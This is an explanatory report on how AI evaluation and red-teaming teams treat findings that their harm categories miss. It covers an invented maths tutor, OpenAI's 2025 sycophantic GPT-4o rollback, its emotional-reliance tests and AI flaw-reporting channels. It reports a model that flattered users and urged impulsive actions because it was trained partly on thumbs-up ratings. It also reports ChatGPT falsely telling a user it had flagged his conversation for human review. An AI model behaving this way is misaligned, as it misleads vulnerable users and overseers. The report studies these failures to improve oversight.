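# How AI Evaluation Teams Handle Failures Their Categories Do Not Cover

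## What an evaluation framework covers and how a finding can fall outside it

An AI evaluation is an organised attempt to find out how an AI system behaves, usually before release and sometimes afterwards. Developers evaluate their own systems, as do government institutes, universities and outside contractors. Much of this work looks for harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot helping someone build a weapon or giving away a stranger's address. Nobody can look for everything, so each team works within an *evaluation framework*, which is the set of harm categories, tests, scoring rules, thresholds and scope limits it uses to judge a system. The framework's organised list of categories is its *taxonomy*.

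Testers and users also report things that no one had planned for. A *finding* is any observation of a system's behaviour that someone reports as a possible problem. An *unclassified finding* is one for which the current framework has no adequate category, test or scope. Some are trivial or mistaken, and others are early signs of a serious *failure mode*, a recurring way in which the system goes wrong. The team has to tell them apart with little help from the framework. Even a careful team can face this problem because of how evaluations work.

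### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot that tutors twelve-year-olds in mathematics. (The company, the chatbot and every number about them are invented.) Its taxonomy has four categories: hate, self-harm, privacy and illegal advice. For illegal advice, the evaluation might have these parts:

1. a harm category, "illegal advice";
2. a written definition, such as "practical help with an act that is a crime where the pupil lives";
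3. test inputs, here 1,000 messages in which a pretend pupil asks for such help, sometimes openly and sometimes under cover of a homework question;
4. a *grader*, a person or model that labels each of the chatbot's replies according to the definition;
5. a threshold, say no more than five harmful replies in the thousand;
6. a decision that depends on the threshold: above five, the company holds back the launch.

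Teams rarely write all of this themselves, and a team that borrows a list of categories also takes on its omissions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on *red-teaming*, deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system fail in order to study the failures. Fifty-three of the papers took their taxonomy from earlier work, 19 used none, and four proposed one. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. The review covers academic venues and may miss industry reports, so the counts may not hold for company teams.

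The choice of grader also matters. Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 replies from two older open-weight models under one automated attack and ran eight common graders on them. The share of replies graded harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. One of the graders, OpenAI's moderation classifier, has no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled harmful, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation. (There was only one annotator, so her labels are a reference point rather than ground truth.) The missing category plausibly explains those 23 misses, but not the other 12. Repairing a grader can help it catch the harms it is supposed to cover, but a harm with no category stays outside the framework however well the grader works.

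Cutoffs can cause a similar problem. With identical scores from 1 to 5, a cutoff of 3 classified 4.6% of the replies as harmful, while counting only the top score classified 1.3% as harmful. A company with a launch threshold of 2% would stop the launch under the first cutoff and go ahead under the second.

### Test sets and red-teaming

The thousand messages about illegal advice are a fixed test set, so the team can run them again on the next version of the tutor and compare the scores. But the scores measure only the harm the messages were written to test for, so they cannot show that the tutor gives girls easier problems than boys.

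Red-teaming leaves more room for unexpected findings because a tester can follow up an odd reply, change approach, and report something nobody asked about. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe red-teaming at Microsoft and say that one of its uses is discovering new categories of harm.

In practice, how much room there is for such findings depends on what testers are told beforehand. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions amounted to little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk area and included a taxonomy of its subcategories. The reviewers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says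 that organising companies' predictions about a model's effects influence whom they recruit and which scenarios they give testers, so the exercises can miss harms the companies did not anticipate.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes an extreme case, drawn from interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it. One of them, an outside expert on risk, helped test a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. People call this red-teaming, but it has the main weakness of a fixed test set, since it can find little that the list's compilers had not already thought of.

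Broad instructions do not guarantee broad coverage. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises and noted that some testers with little time kept returning to one risk area because they could easily get harmful outputs in it.

A team can also choose whether to set its categories before or after it examines the data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people about their red-teaming datasets. One interviewee had fixed 22 categories before testing began. Another gathered real conversations between users and chatbots, then grouped the problems into six types. Grouping afterwards can catch problems no one expected, but it is more subjective because the researcher decides which conversation belongs under which risk.

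### Four ways to fall outside

The tutoring chatbot passes its four tests, and the company starts a trial in several schools. Two months in, a teacher writes to the company. She says her pupils used to try a problem before they asked the chatbot for help, but now many paste the problem in at once, and a few have stopped attempting anything by themselves. She adds that the chatbot's explanations are correct and patient.

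Her report could fall outside an evaluation framework in any of four ways:

1. No category names the problem.
2. A category exists, but it has no test, or the test has no power to block a launch.
3. The company tests for the problem, but it lies outside the scope of the team that receives the report. (*Scope* means the kinds of problem that a team or reporting channel has agreed to consider.)
4. The test examines the wrong unit, for instance single answers when the harm builds up over many.

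The company's framework has no category for the pupils' growing passivity. It is not hate, a privacy violation or a crime, and stretching "self-harm" to fit would send the report to experts in suicide prevention rather than in teaching maths. The problem is known outside the company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists overreliance by users among the things a red team should ask about while a system is still in design. But according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, most of the taxonomies in use lack categories for the risks particular to children and other vulnerable groups. Vocabulary may play a part too. A product manager at a Chinese company that makes AI for schools told Ren and colleagues that his team usually calls misleading content "not good" rather than "harmful". He still wanted to test for it, but a "not good" output has no obvious place on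 a list of harms.

Suppose the company acts on the teacher's concern and adds a fifth category, "dependence", sensibly defined as the pupil doing less of the work unaided than at the start. Until someone writes a test for it, only a document has changed, and the launch review still has four results to consider. If someone writes a test but no one sets a threshold, the review also includes a chart showing a steady decline in unaided work. The reviewers notice the decline, but they have no agreed level at which to stop the launch, so the product ships.

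It is easy to create a category that has no consequences, because the people who find problems often cannot act on them. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. This division of labour is reasonable if the product team agrees there is something to remedy. Several people Ren and colleagues interviewed met with less goodwill. Red-teaming often began only after developers had finished the software, when any deep flaw meant expensive rework, and one tester recalled his boss hinting that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. A 2024 study of six exercises by Feffer and colleagues found that every exercise revealed problematic behaviour and none led to a decision to withhold the model. They suspect that internal teams will probably never recommend withholding a model, given their conflicting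 interests, while outside teams that might recommend it often lack the power to impose it. All six exercises concern systems from 2023 or earlier, and the study relies on what companies chose to disclose, so it is weak evidence about launch decisions today.

Now suppose the dependence test has a threshold and can stop a launch, and a group that studies learning outcomes runs it. The teacher doesn't know this group exists, so she uses the "report a safety problem" button. Her message goes to the safety team, which still covers only the original four categories. The team replies, accurately, that her concern is out of scope. Unless someone forwards the message, the group that could have used it never sees it, even though the company as a whole covers the problem.

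Scope limits can also divide work between companies. The tutoring company probably bought its language model from a larger developer, whose testers would say that they evaluate the model and not what others build with it. CSET found that most red-teaming exercises examine a single model in isolation from the system around it and the later effects of its outputs. It also grants that testers have limited time, which seems right, since a team with no scope limits would finish nothing. But some problems then fall between two teams, and neither tests for them. Work can also be divided very narrowly within a single team. A tester at a Chinese social media platform told Ren and colleagues that each of the team's four members watched a separate set of keywords, and that their discussions did not go beyond the assigned words.

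Finally, suppose the teacher's message reaches the right group. The group checks its test results and finds that the tutor passed. The test consists of 500 questions from stuck pupils, and the grader checks whether each reply gives a useful hint without giving away the whole solution. Nearly all of them do. Each hint is a good reply to a stuck child, even the fortieth, when the child has stopped trying to get unstuck.

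A test of this kind can miss the harm completely. Suppose a pupil at first attempts 80% of problems before asking for help, and each session with the tutor lowers this share by 2% of its current value. The share is 78.4% after one session and about 36% after forty (0.8 × 0.98⁴⁰). A grader who reads one reply could not detect the change, and a grader who reads a whole session would have to notice a drop of less than two percentage points. The right unit to evaluate is a pupil over a term, preferably compared with similar pupils who don't have the tutor, because children may lose interest in fractions for other reasons.

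Tests of single exchanges are common, at least in research. Nineteen of the 22 people in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues worked on single exchanges, and only three on longer conversations. Even those three would have needed a different design to test the tutor, whose effect spans many conversations. Majumdar and colleagues criticize current red-teaming more generally for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting what emerges between the model, its users and their surroundings. The tutor is a fairly pure example of the latter, since a reviewer could read every reply it gave and find nothing wrong with any of them.

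### What evidence exists on how teams respond

A limited search of the research literature found only less direct evidence, and no study that follows unclassified findings through an evaluation team from the first report to the decision.

Companies have published accounts of releases that went wrong, such as OpenAI's on the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025. These post-mortems are first-hand, but the company decides what goes into them. Companies write them because a failure became public, so they overrepresent warnings that proved right and leave out strange reports that the team dismissed and that came to nothing. Other sources include material from one large public flaw-reporting event and surveys of the channels through which outsiders can report problems. Research on taxonomies shows what the lists contain, but not how people use them under a deadline. Older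 studies of how people treat anomalies come from other fields and may not apply to AI teams.

Interview studies give the most direct evidence about evaluation teams. The study by Ren and colleagues is the most useful here because it covers how organisations receive testers' findings. But all its participants worked in China, more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and several were university researchers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 15 of them PhD students. They had invited 16 industry practitioners, and three accepted.

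Other interview studies address the subject indirectly. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models described trouble defining what to measure and turning results into action. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports the difficulties 12 practitioners had with publicly available measurement tools. Its authors caution that their interviews cannot show how widespread those difficulties are.

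The shortage is probably not the result of one limited search. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research up to August 2025, calls practice around generative AI "substantially under-studied" and names access to industry staff as a significant constraint. Companies do not fill the gap themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that early red-teamers had to develop "homegrown" taxonomies of harms, and that the major companies seldom discuss how they determine what counts as harmful. Interviews can establish that a keyword list or a late start hid a problem in a particular workplace, but the number of unclassified findings teams receive and the share they wrongly turn away remain unknown.

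## Emotional reliance on ChatGPT, from first warnings to a standard test

Some people become attached to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now calls this *emotional reliance*. The public record shows that some of its employees were worrying about it in 2020, and that the company added a test for it to its standard checks on new models in October 2025.

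The evidence for this case comes from OpenAI's documents, two papers by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and some journalism. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account. It is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Like other published cases, this one cannot show how often sound warnings go unheeded.

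### Early worries, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could already build products on OpenAI's language model. One was Replika, an app in which users create an AI friend. Many users fell in love with theirs, according to the app's former head of AI. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of the answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance.

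Employees argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule does not cover attachment, since a user can depend on a companion that never writes anything erotic. The original worry still had no category, and the new rule may have made it look settled. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

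More signs came in 2024, when OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to advanced voice mode, a version of ChatGPT that sighs and pauses for breath. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these testers said "thank you" to the chatbot more often and, when testing ended, "I'll miss you". The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for the model behind voice mode, includes a similar line, "This is our last day together". OpenAI judged that such remarks "appear benign" but called for research into how the effects might develop over longer periods.

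The problem now had a name, but OpenAI discussed it under "societal impacts" in the card and had no test for it. The company did test for persuasion, which the same card covers. It set thresholds in advance, surveyed more than 3,800 people about the voice model's effect on their political preferences, and rated the risk from voice as low. A high rating would have stopped deployment until the company had reduced the risk. Emotional reliance got a few paragraphs and a promise of further study. That was defensible at the time, since nobody had shown that a tester who said a fond goodbye to the model had come to any harm. OpenAI did later carry out the study.

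### The studies with MIT

The research began that autumn. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, first built 25 automatic classifiers. Each uses a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. The researchers drew partly on data from the GPT-4o red-teaming, so the testers' experiences helped shape the classifiers.

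The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them, and collected 4,076 survey responses. They also examined about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. By linking conversations from the same account, the team could also follow each person over time. Emotional content stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a small group.

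The second part was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 of them completed four weeks of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended daily conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

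The researchers did not assign participants to heavy or light use, though, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that, for a given amount of use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text, but these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. The Times simplifies this result, reporting that voice made no difference.

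The trial also covered a narrow range of use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes, or about 13 hours over the month. The people in the Times's worst cases used ChatGPT for many hours a day.

The researchers published their results on 21 March 2025. Their joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), warned that emotional use is concentrated in a small group of users, so averages across the platform may not show it. For example, if one user in a thousand comes to harm and the other 999 like their replies slightly better, average satisfaction can still go up. Five weeks later, OpenAI released a model largely because the users who tried it had liked it.

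### The emails of March 2025

In the same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who marvelled at their conversations with ChatGPT. These people believed it understood them better than any human ever had and was helping them grasp deep truths about the universe. Altman passed the emails on to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

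OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were. The team looked for people who were misusing the system, but the people writing to Altman may have been its victims. They were delighted with the product, so their emails did not look like safety reports, and they probably would never have used a button for reporting problems.

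### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing a new version of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The version it chose, known internally as HH, turned out to be markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

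In the post-mortem, OpenAI also explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

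The update went through four kinds of check before launch. The last was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it examined | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed datasets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results "generally looked good", but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy |
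| Spot checks by experts ("vibe checks") | How the model comes across in conversation with experienced staff | Some testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, along with replies on subjects such as suicide and health | HH came from a handful of candidates with the highest safety and intelligence scores |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |

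OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but none of them covered sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI had tests for some other misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Research on emotional reliance had not become part of the deployment process either. A lack of methods does not explain why OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, because Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

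OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well and that users liked "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch. The choice is easy to understand, because the testers had no measurements to weigh against the good results, and a company that held back every release that felt slightly off to someone would release very little.

But the A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well because of that flaw. Daily return visits are ambiguous too, since people may come back because the chatbot is useful or because they are growing dependent on it. And the tests averaged reactions across users, so they could miss harm that developed in a few people over weeks. Of the four checks, only the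 experts' conversations were both open-ended and independent of users' approval.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

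The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older model would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It had removed the most conspicuous sycophancy within days, but a milder form remained in the product.

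In the post-mortem, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough proxy or testers' judgement. This last commitment matters most for unclassified findings because it would let a problem stop a launch before anyone had written a test for it.

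### How clearly did the testers warn?

OpenAI and the Times agree that testers had misgivings before the launch, but they differ on how specific these were. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the article places before the launch decision.

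Both accounts could be literally true, since people can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a test result. Neither source is neutral. OpenAI wrote within a week of the rollback, with direct knowledge of events but a reputation to protect. The employees spoke months later, knowing how the launch had gone, and hindsight can make a vague misgiving seem like a clear warning. Still, the newspaper's version is more detailed and draws on several people's accounts, so it seems more likely than not that someone at OpenAI had named the problem before the release.

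The two versions call for different fixes. If the testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, OpenAI needed a way to turn their impressions into a description that others could check. If they had already identified sycophancy, which was against the Model Spec, OpenAI had that description and needed to give it more weight when deciding whether to launch.

### From the rollback to the new tests

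OpenAI quickly added sycophancy to its evaluation framework. When the company released its next main model in August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a sycophancy test on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI still had no test for emotional dependency. It said that it was working on one with clinicians and researchers, and that the problem was hard to measure partly because it appeared to be rare.

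Meanwhile, reports of harm accumulated. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that people outside the company were hearing about users' distress, though they can't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis.

Reports of psychological harm were also reaching OpenAI's support desk. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours in a ChatGPT conversation that convinced him he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. After he recovered, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports Adler's finding that Brooks had repeatedly written to support staff and described the harm in detail.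 Most replies were generic or misdirected, including advice on personalisation settings, and no one passed the case to the Trust & Safety team. ChatGPT had also told Brooks several times that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do.

Adler also says that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their results were not connected to the rest of the safety work. If he is right, a lack of detection tools cannot fully explain the failure. The people who received Brooks's reports treated them as a product question, and the classifiers' results did not reach anyone who would act on them.

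OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October 2025, and on 27 October it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI announced there that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future releases. This was about fourteen months after the GPT-4o card named emotional reliance as a risk.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from tests of emotional reliance and mental health. The emotional reliance set checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health set checks whether replies break its rules for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that break no rule. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1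 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported the same tests for a new model and gave new scores for the two earlier ones.

| Test set | Published | August model | October model | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 | |
| Emotional reliance | November 2025 | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Mental health | October 2025 | 0.273 | 0.926 | |
| Mental health | November 2025 | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |

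According to a footnote to the October scores, these tests did not exist when the August model launched, so the launch review could not have shown these results. OpenAI ran the tests on the model afterwards. On the first version of the tests, 49% of the August model's replies about emotional reliance broke the rules, as did 73% of those about mental health. These were its two worst results among the 13 categories in the table.

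OpenAI built the test sets from difficult cases in which its existing models were falling short, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The company used its written descriptions of good and bad replies both to train the October model and to track its performance, so that model's much higher scores partly reflect its having learned the company's own rules. The tests were also unstable. The same August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in November, so comparisons make sense only within one document.

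OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "slightly worse" than the October model on its emotional reliance and mental health tests, but the share of bad replies roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%, and doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further. That may have been reasonable, since an early A/B test of real use showed a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Emotional reliance now had a category and a routine test, but the system card didn't say what score would have led OpenAI to hold the model back.

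### Clinicians and the size of the problem

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the October work by writing ideal answers, advising on the approach and rating replies. Their ratings showed a smaller improvement than the automated scores. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on mental health from the new model than from GPT-4o. The automated scores showed failures falling by roughly 95% on emotional reliance and 90% on mental health between the August and October models. The two comparisons used different older models and different samples, so the figures do not contradict each other.

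The clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply was desirable. Their verdicts matched in 71% to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if two raters each rejected half of the replies at random. The automated grader therefore applies a standard on which trained people partly disagree.

OpenAI also estimated *prevalence*, the share of users or messages in which a problem occurs. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share whose conversations included explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent was also 0.15%. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total. Based on the Times's figure of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

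OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change materially, partly because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when the problem is rare. The estimates also include people who show signs of a problem whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because that range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted those whose messages showed symptoms in one week.

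Outside tests in late 2025 supported part of the company's claim but also showed two weaknesses that bear directly on emotional reliance. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health issues, but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. MIT researchers found much better responses in simulated mental health crises, but weaker ones when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

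Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Longer conversations, 2026

The 2025 tests used long conversations, but the text was fixed in advance and the grader judged only the final reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can drift as a real one might, and the grader judges every reply. OpenAI made the change partly because its models were scoring too close to the top of the older tests to tell them apart.

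OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported in May that the new model was largely comparable to its predecessor on these tests. It scored lower on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. The company said it would look into the differences between the test results and the user trials.

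The simulated conversations match the problem better, but their scoring still has a weakness. The score is the share of all replies that comply with policy, so a conversation with one seriously harmful reply among forty scores 97.5%. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement on these measures and noted that they cover only policy violations. A chatbot could score perfectly while its user withdrew from friends, much as the invented maths tutor could give forty good hints to a child who had stopped trying.

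OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses risks that emerge across separate conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time if a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

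This work does not yet cover emotional reliance. The simulated tests and the safety notes could therefore both miss a person who relies on ChatGPT a little more each week, always in a new conversation. Phang and colleagues had already tracked individual users over time in their study of voice mode, so OpenAI has at least one way to look for this pattern. But that method requires months of real use, which a new model does not have before launch.

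## How reports are sorted and where unfamiliar ones are rejected

Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support desk never reached the safety staff. That was a failure of *triage*, the first sorting of reports into those to investigate, redirect or reject. A finding from outside a company typically has to get through six steps:

1. The reporter chooses a channel.
2. The team checks whether the report is in scope.
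3. The team judges whether the problem is significant.
4. The team judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The team compares the finding with the system's documentation.
6. The team decides, and the reporter may appeal.

Real teams merge or reorder these steps. Outsiders can see part of the first two because many companies publish their reporting rules. A rare public record of the later steps comes from Generative Red Team 2, a 2024 event whose organisers wrote down how they judged reports.

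### Choosing a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies that build AI products. For 96 of them (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. They may have missed a few channels, but a member of the public would probably miss the same ones. Another 40% of the companies ran *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for valid reports. The rest took reports without paying or gave only a contact address.

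Where reporting channels exist, the reporter has to work out which one accepts the finding. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels before designing a shared reporting form. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know what channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The channels differ first in what they accept. An *incident* has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Longpre and colleagues define *vulnerability* and *hazard* almost identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals use the term *vulnerability*, and safety engineers use *hazard*.

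| Channel | Whose systems | What it accepts | Taxonomy on the form | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Flaws, tactics | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Flaws | 8–9 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Its own | Safety incidents | Harms | 6–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Flaws | 4 |
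| CERT/CC (Carnegie Mellon University) | Any | Vulnerabilities | None | 13 |
| CISA (US cybersecurity agency) | Any | Security incidents | Impacts | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI systems) | Any | All incidents | Impacts, harms | 15 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | Domains | 6 |
| 0DIN (Mozilla's AI bug bounty) | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents (previously reported only) | Tactics | 9 |
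| AI Incident Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | None | 7 |
| AIAAIC (repository run by independent researchers) | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | None | 9 |
| OECD framework | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | Harms | 7 |

The taxonomies also classify different things. Flaws are what is wrong with the system, tactics are how an attacker exploits it, impacts are what happens to the system, and harms are what happens to people. A reporter who sends one finding to three channels may have to give it three labels that do not translate into one another. "None" in the table means only that the form has no question on the topic. The AI Incident Database, for example, classifies harms but works out some of the details after submission.

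The teacher's report that her pupils were becoming more passive is closest to a hazard, which five of the 12 channels accept. But the OECD framework has no public form yet, and the AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database or AIAAIC might record her concern, though neither could make the tutoring company act on it. The four company channels cover only their owners' systems, and three of them are for reporting vulnerabilities.

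A poor form can also lead to a rejection later. Forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, counting both required and optional fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need the model's version, the product through which the person reached it, and the person's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest, so a reporter can answer every question and still send something the developer cannot reproduce. Only three of the 12 channels allow anonymous reports, and the lack of anonymity elsewhere may deter employees and patients in particular.

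### The scope check

The scope check takes a team the least effort of any step, since a reviewer can often apply it after reading a report's title. Reports of a new kind of problem are also most likely to be rejected here, because the people who wrote the scope were thinking of problems they already knew.

Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies and found that only 48 mention AI problems in their rules. They counted how often these companies listed each type of AI problem as in or out of scope. In the table, *prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, a *jailbreak* is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, and *model extraction* means stealing a model by querying it.

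| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly agree about problems that break an ordinary security rule, such as one customer seeing another's files, but they disagree about problems with what a model says. To justify exclusions, eight companies cited the lack of a demonstrable impact, seven said the model was expected to behave that way, five wanted problems they could reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly.

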